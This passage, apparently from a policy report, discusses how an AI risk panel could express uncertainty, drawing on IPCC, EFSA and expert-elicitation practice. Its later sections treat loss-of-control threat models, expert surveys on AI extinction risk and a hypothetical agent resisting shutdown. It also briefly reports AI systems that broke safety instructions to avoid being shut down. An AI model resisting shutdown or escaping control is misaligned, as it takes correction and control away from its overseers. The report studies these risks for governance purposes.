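The error an AI panel is most likely to repeat is writing "no evidence" when nobody has looked. Models go out of date so quickly that there will be no studies to cite for most models and most harms. Before reporting that a harm has not appeared, the panel should ask who looked for it and whether they would have noticed it. Elwood and Karipidis set a good example with the New Zealand brain cancer data by giving the size of increase that the data can exclude. The panel should use different wording for a harm that nobody has measured and one for which, for example, two studies would have detected a 15% increase and found none.

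Medicine's starting levels would also work poorly for AI research. AI has so few randomised trials that nearly every study would start at low, and the ratings would barely separate a careful study of payroll records from a poor survey. The occasional randomised trial, such as one on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, would outrank the rest even if it tested models that people no longer use. A panel could guard against that by rating a study down for indirectness whenever the models it tested are much weaker than current ones.

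A panel may be more tempted to favour capability evaluations, since there are many of them and they produce exact numbers. Their successes and failures deserve different treatment. Mevissen and colleagues let a positive tumour result stand despite negative ones. That rule works badly for rare events that also happen by chance, but much better for testing whether a model can break into a secured network. A model doesn't do that by luck in the way that a rat gets a tumour, so one verified success shows that it can do it under those conditions. Failures show much less, because a better prompt, more computing time or better tools might have changed the result.

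Sensible people set the burden of proof differently. A developer may treat a model as safe until someone demonstrates harm, while a critic may treat it as dangerous until someone demonstrates safety. When there is little evidence, each can truthfully say that the other has not proved their case. The WHO's experience with respirators also suggests that assessors may ask for more proof when a finding would be expensive to act on. An AI panel will face the same pressure if a finding could delay the release of a major model. Before it reads the studies, the panel should therefore write down what evidence would lead it to say yes and what would lead it to say no, and state that anything in between means "not known".

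## Putting confidence and probability into words and numbers

Ordinary words are a poor way to tell readers how far assessors trust their evidence, because one reader takes "likely" to mean slightly better than even and another nearly certain. Many assessment bodies therefore use calibrated language, a fixed set of words for confidence or likelihood, each with a published meaning. The IPCC has done so since its 2001 report. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the panel's present rules, which were written partly in response to an outside review of the IPCC that year.

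### How IPCC authors grade a finding

For each finding, a team of authors rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team also rates agreement as low, medium or high, based on how far the research supports the same conclusion, not on a vote among the authors.

The team then turns the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for this. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but two teams could reasonably give different levels to the same pair of ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues do say when authors should give a level at all:

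| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or likelihood |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings |

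Three of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement have no specific rule. One of them is medium evidence with medium agreement, which must be very common in a young field.

Authors add a likelihood only if they can support a probability with statistics, models or a structured survey of experts. If a process is poorly understood, authors give only the ratings for evidence and agreement. If they know only the direction of a change or its rough size, they can give a level of confidence. If they have a range, they should attach a likelihood to it where possible. They should give a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence in it, so they don't need to state the confidence as well.

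The likelihood words have these meanings. The last column gives EFSA's scale, which uses nearly the same words.

| Term | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (EFSA: almost certain) | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% |
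| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | 1–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (EFSA: almost impossible) | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. They prefer numbers, such as 90–95%, when there is enough information. They also recommend that team members write down their own estimates before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The chapter must contain a "traceable account" of how the team reached its conclusion.

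Choosing between confidence and likelihood can be awkward in practice. For *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood (2020) interviewed 14 people involved in two special reports. One, a chapter author, described their team's glacier projections. The team had a uniform set of model results that it could analyse statistically, but it considered the models too simple for projections a century ahead, so it gave "medium confidence" and no likelihood. That seems the right decision under the rules, but the interviewee admitted that the team had not always done the same.

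### The IPBES boxes and EFSA's percentages

IPBES sorts its findings into four boxes, according to the amount and quality of evidence and the level of agreement:

| | Less evidence | More evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Established but incomplete | Well established |
| **Low agreement** | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

This is cruder than the IPCC's five levels, but it separates questions that hardly anyone has studied from questions that many people have studied with conflicting results. The IPCC's "low confidence" can mean either. Whether glyphosate damages DNA would have been "unresolved" in 2015, because there were plenty of tests and they disagreed. Most questions about the social effects of an AI model released last month would be "inconclusive", because hardly anyone would have studied them yet. More studies of the same kind would help with inconclusive questions but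 possibly not with unresolved ones, where someone needs to find out why the existing tests disagree.

In its 2018 guidance, EFSA asks experts to start with a numerical probability that a conclusion is true, taking into account every source of uncertainty they can identify, including those left out of any calculation. Words then help express that number. Experts who can't narrow the probability at all report that they cannot reach a conclusion.

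This works only if the question is precise enough for someone to check the answer, at least in principle. "Will more than 5% of children exceed the safe intake of this additive?" is precise enough, but "Will AI damage democracy?" would first need someone to specify the damage, the country and the date. EFSA already gets narrow questions, but an AI panel would have to narrow some of its own.

EFSA's ranges also don't overlap, whereas the IPCC's "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%. Most people who hear "likely" assume the speaker would have said "very likely" if they had meant it, so EFSA's version fits ordinary speech better. The IPCC's version suits an author who knows only that the probability is at least 66%, but that author could write "66–100%" instead, and readers wouldn't have to learn an unusual meaning of "likely".

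### Two likely steps

Describing probabilities in words also obscures what happens when one event depends on another. Suppose a panel finds it likely that criminals will obtain a certain AI model within a year, and likely that the model can shut down a typical hospital's computers. Many readers would conclude that such an attack is likely to be possible within the year.

If two independent steps each have a probability of 66%, the probability of both is 0.66 × 0.66, or 44%. On the IPCC's scale, that is "about as likely as not". A third such step would lower the probability to 29%, which is "unlikely".

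The steps may not be independent. With two steps at 66%, the probability that both happen could be anything from 32%, if one always happens when the other doesn't, to 66%, if they always happen together. A panel can avoid this problem by estimating how likely the second step is if the first has happened, then multiplying that by the probability of the first.

The panel can't calculate the probability of a chain of findings from likelihood terms alone. Two steps at 95% are both "likely" on the IPCC's scale, and together they come to about 90%, which is "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to judge each step of a conditional finding separately. This is good practice because it shows where a chain is weakest, but the panel still has to calculate the probability of the whole chain, so it needs to record a number for each likelihood term it uses.

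### How readers understand the words

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest test of how the public understands the IPCC's probability terms. The study used 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities that the authors meant. Some could consult the IPCC's table of meanings, while others saw the numerical range beside the term in the sentence.

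People's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Printing the numerical range in the sentence brought the estimates closer to the official meanings and helped people tell the terms apart. In earlier American experiments, this format had also worked better than giving people the table. Readers' interpretations in those experiments had varied with their politics and views on climate change.

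David Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for SciDev.Net, that these cautious readings could dilute the IPCC's message, because people would underestimate how likely some events are. The same habit leads people to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 25% will be more frightened of a catastrophe than the IPCC intended. An AI panel that discusses both common harms and remote disasters could therefore lead the same reader to underestimate the first and overestimate the second.

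Printing the numerical range beside each probability word adds a few characters per sentence. Budescu (2016) urged the IPCC to do this at a meeting in Oslo, and added that authors should be free to narrow a word's range when their data allow. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, for example, an author with better data could write "likely (65–75%)". That would also make it easier to combine the probabilities of separate steps. IPCC summaries have nevertheless continued to define most of their terms in a footnote, where readers have to look for them.

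### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Experts sometimes fear that the public will stop believing them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this in four experiments and a field trial on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read short news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration statistics. Some texts gave only a figure, and others added a numerical range or a warning in words that the figure was uncertain.

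People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Verbal warnings accounted for most of the fall, while a numerical range had little effect, even on contested subjects. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same with COVID-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but made no difference to trust in the source.

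*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, covers older studies with less reassuring results. When an official agency gave a range for an environmental health risk, 25% to 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty or competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. A panel should expect to lose a few people's trust whatever it does.

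These experiments measure how ordinary readers react to a single text. They don't show what happens when a company's lawyers search a report for words like "uncertain". One IPCC author complained in a survey that opponents often use uncertainty statements to dismiss the reports entirely. I doubt leaving the statements out would help much, because opponents would then attack the first confident claim that turned out to be wrong.

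### How consistently experts use the scale

The survey with that complaint was by Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*. In 2018 they asked experts contributing to the IPCC's sixth assessment what range of probabilities they would attach to various phrases. They then checked whether each range fell inside the official one:

| Phrase | Ranges that matched the guidance |
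|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

These are poor results for people who write the reports, although the test was strict. An expert who answered "60–80%" for "likely" failed, even though most of that range falls within the official one. The official range for "very unlikely" is 10 percentage points wide, while the experts' ranges for it averaged 16 points, so many were too wide to pass.

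The drop at "medium confidence" may not be a simple mistake, because the experts gave wider ranges when the phrase came with medium confidence. That is sensible if confidence describes how well founded a probability is. Under the 2010 rules, a likelihood shouldn't come with medium confidence, but IPCC reports contain such pairs, and Kause and colleagues took some of their test sentences from those reports.

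When shown limited evidence with low agreement, only 12% of the experts declined to give a confidence level, although the guidance says to report only the evidence and agreement ratings in such cases. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. An AI panel will draw heavily on social scientists and engineers.

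Some of this is a matter of training, but some social scientists think the scale doesn't suit their subject. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" A probability might be useful for a specific forecast that economists make with the theory, but it is no use for the theory itself, which a panel could reasonably leave ungraded.

Janzwood's interviews suggest that haste is a problem too. Most authors do IPCC work on top of their normal jobs, and some teams added the uncertainty terms only after they had written the text. Terms added that late only label conclusions the authors have already reached. Authors would probably read the studies differently if they had to choose between "medium" and "high" before writing a paragraph.

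### Do confidence and likelihood overlap?

The most serious objection to the IPCC's system is that even its authors disagree about how its two main scales relate. Janzwood discusses the statement that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" shrunk in every month of the year since 1979. This could mean that the authors are at least 90% sure that it has. It could also mean that a particular analysis produced a probability of at least 90%, and the authors still have to say how far they trust that analysis. Most of the people Janzwood interviewed favoured the second reading, but one treated "very confident" and "very likely" as roughly the same.

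The IPCC has added to the confusion by changing what "confidence" means. Its fourth assessment, in 2007, defined "high confidence" as about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct. Its 2010 guidance dropped the number and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. The reports also don't settle what a likelihood is. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the likelihoods do not consistently represent either frequencies in data or the authors' degrees of belief.

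In principle the two scales measure different things, as with the neighbour's poorly founded 60% for the icy step, and this is the usual defence of them. But someone deciding whether to salt the step wants to know how likely a fall is, all things considered, and neither scale alone is certain to provide that.

Janzwood would keep both scales and explain them better. Authors would name the analysis behind each likelihood and give a separate level of confidence for the finding as a whole. In 2017, Katharine Mach and colleagues, some of whom helped write the 2010 guidance, proposed replacing the confidence scale with five levels of "scientific understanding". A third proposal ties confidence to the width of the probability range. A team might have high confidence that a probability lies between 30% and 90%, but low confidence that it lies between 55% and 65%. This makes logical sense, but I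 suspect many readers would find it hard to follow.

EFSA's approach seems easier for an AI panel. The panel would give one probability range that accounts for its doubts about the studies, then describe the evidence in plain words. A statement like "40–80%, based on two small trials" is hard to misread. The range would often be embarrassingly wide, but readers would learn how uncertain the panel is.

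The IPCC has not made any of these changes so far. Its *Background material* (2026) for a workshop that February still gives the 2010 guidance as the source for confidence statements. The scientists who prepared it, whose views the IPCC has not endorsed, describe GRADE as complementary to the guidance and see a case for more detailed rules on particular kinds of evidence. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Michael Mastrandrea, propose one version of such rules in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026), under which authors would base their confidence statements on systematic reviews. The next assessment is already under way. The IPCC (2026) invited experts to comment on the first draft of its physical science report between 10 August and 2 October, so a major change would now reach that report's authors in the middle of their work.

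### How the AI reports word uncertainty

The executive summaries of the two AI assessments mostly use ordinary English. Here are some of their phrases, with what a reader can recover from each:

| Report | Phrase | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | The gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | No grade or probability |
| United Nations | AI agents "will soon complete tasks" that take programmers days or weeks, if the trend continues | A condition, but no date and no probability that the trend continues |
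| United Nations | "One study" found that the length of certain tasks doubles every four to seven months | A range, and a hint that the evidence is limited |
| Bengio and colleagues | AI adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%" | Probably more than 50%, but nothing closer |
| Bengio and colleagues | Companies "could not rule out the possibility" that new models would help novices develop biological weapons | Only that the probability is above zero |

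Bengio and colleagues' most important forecast is also their hardest to interpret. They write that between now and 2030 it is "plausible" that AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. This covers almost every possible outcome, so the forecast would be true almost whatever happened. A finance minister planning for 2030 needs to know whether the probability of dramatic acceleration is 5% or 50%.

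Bengio writes in his foreword that the 2026 edition uses scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Both are more specific than "plausible". The summary would have been more useful if it had included a few of those forecasts and identified who made them.

Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as plain fact, without a grade, when the evidence is overwhelming. Some of the UN Panel's findings fit this rule, such as its reports that people now circulate AI-generated sexual abuse material of children more often and that criminals have used AI in cyberattacks. The Panel also usefully separates laboratory results from events in ordinary use, for example when it describes AI systems that broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

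The degree of agreement is harder to work out. The Panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" of its members, but this applies to the document as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether specialists agree more about cyberattacks than about jobs. A government also can't easily compare the two assessments, because if one body writes "may" and the other "plausible" about the same danger, they could mean the same probability or very different ones.

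### The call for calibrated language, and false precision

Tucker and colleagues have asked the UN Panel to use calibrated language so that readers can see how strong the evidence is for each competing position. Rishi Bommasani, who later joined the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report, made a similar case before the Panel existed. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), he argued that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should learn from the IPCC. He praised the IPCC for using standard likelihood terms to reflect disagreement honestly when its authors cannot reach consensus. But a likelihood term alone cannot show whether experts disagree, because "about as likely as not" could mean that every expert says 50%, or that half say 10% and half say 90%.

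The main worry about giving AI risks a number is false precision. There is no long record of AI takeovers or AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a rate. If forty experts settle on 12%, newspapers will report it as if someone had measured it, and people may still cite the figure after the AI models it described have been replaced. Some panel members will also refuse, with good reason, to give a number.

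Vague words don't remove this problem, however, because readers and authors still attach their own numbers to them. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible, had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked colleagues who had approved the same words, and who believed they agreed about the risk, their estimates ran from 20% to 80%.

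A panel can avoid most false precision by giving wide ranges. A range such as 5% to 40% is openly imprecise, but it still rules out both "negligible" and "more likely than not". If the evidence can't support even a wide range, as with some of the most severe outcomes, the panel should say so and give no probability.

Numbers also let outsiders check the panel's record, which they can't do if the panel only says that something "will soon" happen. If the panel gives many forecasts a probability of about 70%, roughly 70% of them should come true. Climate scientists may have to wait until 2100 to check some of their projections, but many claims about AI can be checked within a year or two. The UN Panel could publish a score for its past forecasts with each annual report and correct itself if it had been too confident.

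Calibrated language can lead authors to drop low-confidence findings from summaries, and an AI panel should guard against this. Janzwood found that such findings are fairly common in the chapters of IPCC special reports but almost disappear from the summaries, which are all that most governments read. One author imagined officials objecting, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." Mastrandrea and colleagues had intended authors to reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and to explain why they included them. In AI, the areas of major concern are often those with the weakest evidence, so a panel that included only its firmest findings in its summary would leave out much of what governments most need to know.

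## Assessing severe outcomes with little direct evidence

Some of the outcomes that governments most want a panel to judge have never happened, so there are no past cases to count, and the available models may leave out the process that would cause the damage. The IPCC had this problem in 2007 with the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, and many readers misunderstood how far the sea might rise.

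### The 2007 sea-level range

Seas rise because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. When the IPCC published its *Fourth Assessment Report* in 2007, scientists could calculate expansion and melting fairly well, but not how much glaciers might speed up in a warmer climate. The IPCC acknowledged that models of key processes behind rapid ice flow did not yet exist. The *Fourth Assessment Report* therefore assumed that the recent speed-up would continue unchanged, which added only about 3.5 cm over 110 years. It projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 cm between the late twentieth century and the 2090s, depending on emissions and the model used.

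The IPCC also tried two other assumptions. If the speed-up was temporary, the rise would be 2 cm smaller. If it grew as the world warmed, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher. The IPCC said it could not assess the likelihood of any of the three assumptions, yet it based the headline range on just one. The models also failed to account for all of the past rise. Seas rose by about 1.8 mm a year between 1961 and 2003, but the known causes added up to 0.7 mm a year less, so the IPCC wrote that its projections might be too low.

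Most of this was deep in a long chapter. The highest figure in the table in the summary for governments was 0.59 metres, and a sentence said that larger values "cannot be excluded". The upper limit had fallen from 0.89 metres in 2001, according to an article on Grist, an environmental news site. A reader who compared the two summaries could easily have thought the danger had receded. But according to the 2007 chapter, the 2001 ranges would have been similar to its own if both reports had treated uncertainty the same way.

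In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) objected that the IPCC's drive for consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then anchor on the published numbers. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The IPCC's 2001 summary gave a figure for its possible contribution after 2100, but the 2007 summary left it out. Oppenheimer and colleagues said that where the models failed, the IPCC could have used simpler calculations from observations or the structured judgement of experts.

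In *A closer look at the IPCC report*, Solomon, Alley and colleagues (2008) called this criticism misleading and pointed to the caveats in the summary. Solomon had co-chaired the group that wrote the 2007 report. In *Response*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) replied that people often cited the 59 cm without any caveat. Their argument was stronger, because an engineer designing a sea wall needs a height, and the only heights in the table left out faster ice flow.

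### Do scientists understate danger?

This problem grew worse in the years before 2007, when observations showed parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models had simulated. Scientists trusted the models less as a result. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) reproduces the abstract of a study by O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer of how the earlier consensus on the ice sheet broke down. The IPCC dropped an estimate that its authors no longer agreed on, which made its summary less worrying even though the new evidence was worrying.

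Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), think this reflects a wider habit of "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. They cite comparisons of past projections with what happened. For example, sea level rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, whereas the IPCC's 2001 report had projected less than 2 mm. Hansen (2007) had already warned of "a danger in excessive caution" about ice sheets.

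Brysse and colleagues describe four options that the IPCC had in 2007:

1. use the flawed ice-sheet models and explain their flaws
2. publish several simpler estimates and discuss how credible each one was
3. call the published range a probable lower bound
4. assume that ice flow would stay much as it was

The IPCC chose the fourth option. Several of the scientists involved told the interviewers that this was the best possible judgement given the information they had. That may be true of the number, but the IPCC could have taken the third option without any new science by changing the wording.

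RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, doubts the least-drama theory and argues that the same examples show a bias towards quantitative over qualitative reasoning. The ice-sheet case fits both explanations, because the process that scientists couldn't quantify was also the alarming one. A better test would be a process that nobody could model but that would probably reduce the harm. We would expect scientists to include it if they prefer mild conclusions and to omit it if they prefer numbers. The record is also short, and it is mixed because the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than followed.

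An AI panel should take RealClimate's explanation seriously even if it turns out to be wrong about climate. Test scores are easy to put in a table, but the chance that people could stop an AI system that resisted them is much harder to quantify. A panel could therefore fill its summary with test scores without meaning to play down the danger.

### The 2021 remedy

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2021 kept its main projections apart from a much worse case. ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, a digest from a group that works on snow and ice, gives the figures for 2100:

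| Case | Rise by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Very low emissions | 0.28–0.55 m |
| Intermediate emissions | 0.44–0.76 m |
| Very high emissions | 0.63–1.01 m |
| Very high emissions, with poorly understood loss of Antarctic ice | up to about 2 m |

The IPCC gave the last case low confidence, drew it as a dashed line outside the main ranges, and said only that such a rise could not be ruled out. This presentation is much more useful than the 2007 table. A council planning a car park near the beach can use the main range, while the builders of a nuclear power station on the same coast can check whether the plant would survive a 2-metre rise. But the IPCC gave no probability for the worst case, so readers can't tell whether its chance is one in ten or one in a thousand.

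### False alarms

A panel that gives more space to severe outcomes will sometimes warn of things that don't happen. In February 1992, NASA announced that a large hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. Its scientists had measured very high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone. But the late winter was warmer than expected, the icy cloud particles needed for the reactions didn't form, and no hole appeared.

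Brysse and colleagues recount that the *Washington Times* then accused NASA of crying wolf, and the *Wall Street Journal* called the episode a blow to the agency's credibility. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, an Arctic hole did open, comparable to the Antarctic hole in some years. NASA had warned in 1992 only that a hole *could* open, so the warm winter didn't prove the warning wrong. NASA would have been easier to defend if it had published a probability and said that the outcome depended on the weather.

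The best-known count of false alarms comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had cited as needless regulation, and found that only four were false alarms. One was the American swine flu programme of 1976, which vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that did not occur. The vaccine gave a small number of them a paralysing illness. The other three concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Most of the rest were real risks, cases that science had not yet settled, or alarms on which no regulator had acted.

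This is good evidence that critics exaggerate how often regulators overreact, but it doesn't mean that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner started from a list of accusations of overreaction, not all warnings. They also left out alarms that regulators ignored, although these can frighten people too. Some of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms.

### How structured expert elicitation works

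When records and models both fail, a panel can still ask specialists for their judgement. Structured expert elicitation is a way of collecting probabilities from experts that tries to limit the usual errors of guesswork and committee discussion. The IPCC drew on one such exercise for its worst case in 2021, in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues had questioned 22 ice-sheet specialists. There are several protocols, but most follow roughly these steps:

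1. The organisers write a question with a definite answer, including a date and a threshold.
2. They choose experts from different fields and schools of thought, and record their interests.
3. Everyone receives the same summary of the evidence.
4. The experts practise on questions whose answers the organisers know but they don't.
5. Each expert privately gives a low, a high and a central estimate, with reasons.
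6. The organisers show everyone the estimates without names, and the group discusses the reasons.
7. Each expert privately revises their estimates or keeps them.
8. The organisers combine the answers by a rule they chose in advance, and publish the individual answers too.

The practice questions also show whose judgement to trust. Suppose an expert gives ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, but only five out of ten do. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 600 tries, so this one is almost certainly overconfident. Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who are well calibrated and give narrow ranges. In the Sheffield method, the group instead agrees on what a reasonable outsider would believe after hearing the discussion.

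Neither method adds knowledge the experts lack. Cooke's weights help most when the practice questions resemble the real one, as they can for ice-sheet specialists, who can practise on measurements of ice. AI specialists can practise by predicting AI systems' scores on next year's tests, but those who do this well may be no better than anyone else at predicting a catastrophe.

### Four estimates and three headlines

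The method used to combine experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose four experts put the probability of a disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 12.8%. The median, halfway between the two middle estimates, is 5.5%. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together, is 2.5%. A government that acts on any risk above 5% would act if it used the mean or the median, but not if it used the geometric mean.

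The rules also respond differently when one expert changes their mind:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 40% | 12.8% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| The highest rises to 80% | 22.8% | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| The lowest falls to 0.001% | 12.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |

The most worried expert largely determines the mean, while an extreme sceptic affects the geometric mean much more than the mean. The mean makes sense if one of the four experts understands the problem correctly and nobody knows which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all four are roughly estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, but a single answer of zero makes the result zero. The median resists extreme answers, but it would stay at 5.5% even if the most worried expert became certain of disaster.

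No rule for combining estimates is right for every case, so a panel should choose one before it sees the estimates, and should publish the rule and all the estimates together. A summary such as "Experts put the risk at 5.5%" leaves out the most important result, that the highest estimate is 400 times the lowest.

### Estimates of losing control of AI

When the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined this summer's breach of Hugging Face by AI agents, it did not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control, according to its page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026). Readers who want a number will look for one elsewhere. But the Panel also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, which avoids the mistake the WHO made over airborne COVID-19.

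The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, said that opinion on loss of control of AI varied greatly. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the report said that some experts considered this outcome implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe.

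In the largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. One group estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean about 16%. A second group estimated the probability that this would happen *because people could not control advanced AI*. That is a narrower event, so it can't be more probable, but the median answer was 10%. The wording evidently changed what people thought about. Grace and colleagues had invited researchers who published AI research, whether or not they studied its dangers, and most didn't reply.

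In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an exercise similar to an expert elicitation, in which participants exchanged arguments for months and could revise their forecasts. The AI specialists' final median forecast was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, was 0.38%. The discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. When the institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. It also found no clear link between participants' accuracy and their level of concern, so giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters would not have resolved the disagreement.

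Both exercises are old by the standards of AI, and neither measures loss of control as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it. The Panel's definition covers any case where people can't dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own, which could include a harmless program that escaped control for an afternoon. The surveys were about the end of humanity or something nearly as bad, so quoting 5% beside the Panel's definition would mislead readers.

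The Panel could commission its own elicitation with narrower questions. It could ask, for example, how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, an AI agent will run for 30 days on computers its developer doesn't control, despite attempts to stop it. It could then ask how likely such an event would be to cause many deaths. The Panel would learn the answer to the first question within two years. Experts' answers to both would show whether they disagree about how capable agents will be or about how much harm would follow.

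### What risk models can and cannot add

A risk model breaks a disaster into steps and estimates each one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as combining scenarios, which trace the path from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe each path is. The paper notes that an AI system's test score is only an input to such a model.

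When he announced the brief for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Yoshua Bengio named three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: it has a goal they didn't intend, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. A simple model could add a fourth step, that people fail to stop the system before it does severe harm. Suppose experts gave these four steps probabilities of 30%, 10%, 30% and 10% for a given year (the numbers are invented), each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The product is 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100.

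That figure is less precise than it looks, because small errors multiply too. The answer rises to 7.3% if every step is really three times as likely, and falls to about 0.001% if every step is a third as likely. Four unrelated errors would rarely all point the same way, but a single mistake could affect several steps. For example, someone who underestimates how capable agents will become will probably also overestimate how easily people can contain and stop them. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

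One way to estimate the chance of a severe outcome with little direct evidence is to add up the chances of the many chains of smaller failures that could lead to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which used it to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. In 1978 a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small leak and errors by its operators. The study had identified both as important sources of danger, so it was more useful for showing how reactors might fail than for estimating how often they would.

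AI is harder to assess. Jackson and colleagues note that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can broadly identify in advance how a system may fail, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that people use for almost anything. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. It asks assessors to place each risk in a broad band, such as a factor of ten, and to write down every assumption. Even so, a model can include only the paths to harm that someone has thought of. If it leaves out an important one, its estimate of the total risk may be too low, for the same reason that the 2007 sea-level range was.

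The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on what that is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most existing standards for managing AI risk predate today's general-purpose systems.

For now, a panel would learn more from a model's estimates for each step than from its total. If two experts put the yearly risk at 0.1% and 40%, a model might show that they agree about how often agents acquire bad goals but disagree almost entirely about whether people would stop one in time. Researchers can test part of that disagreement, for instance by running exercises in which staff try to shut down an agent that resists.

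### How much evidence to demand

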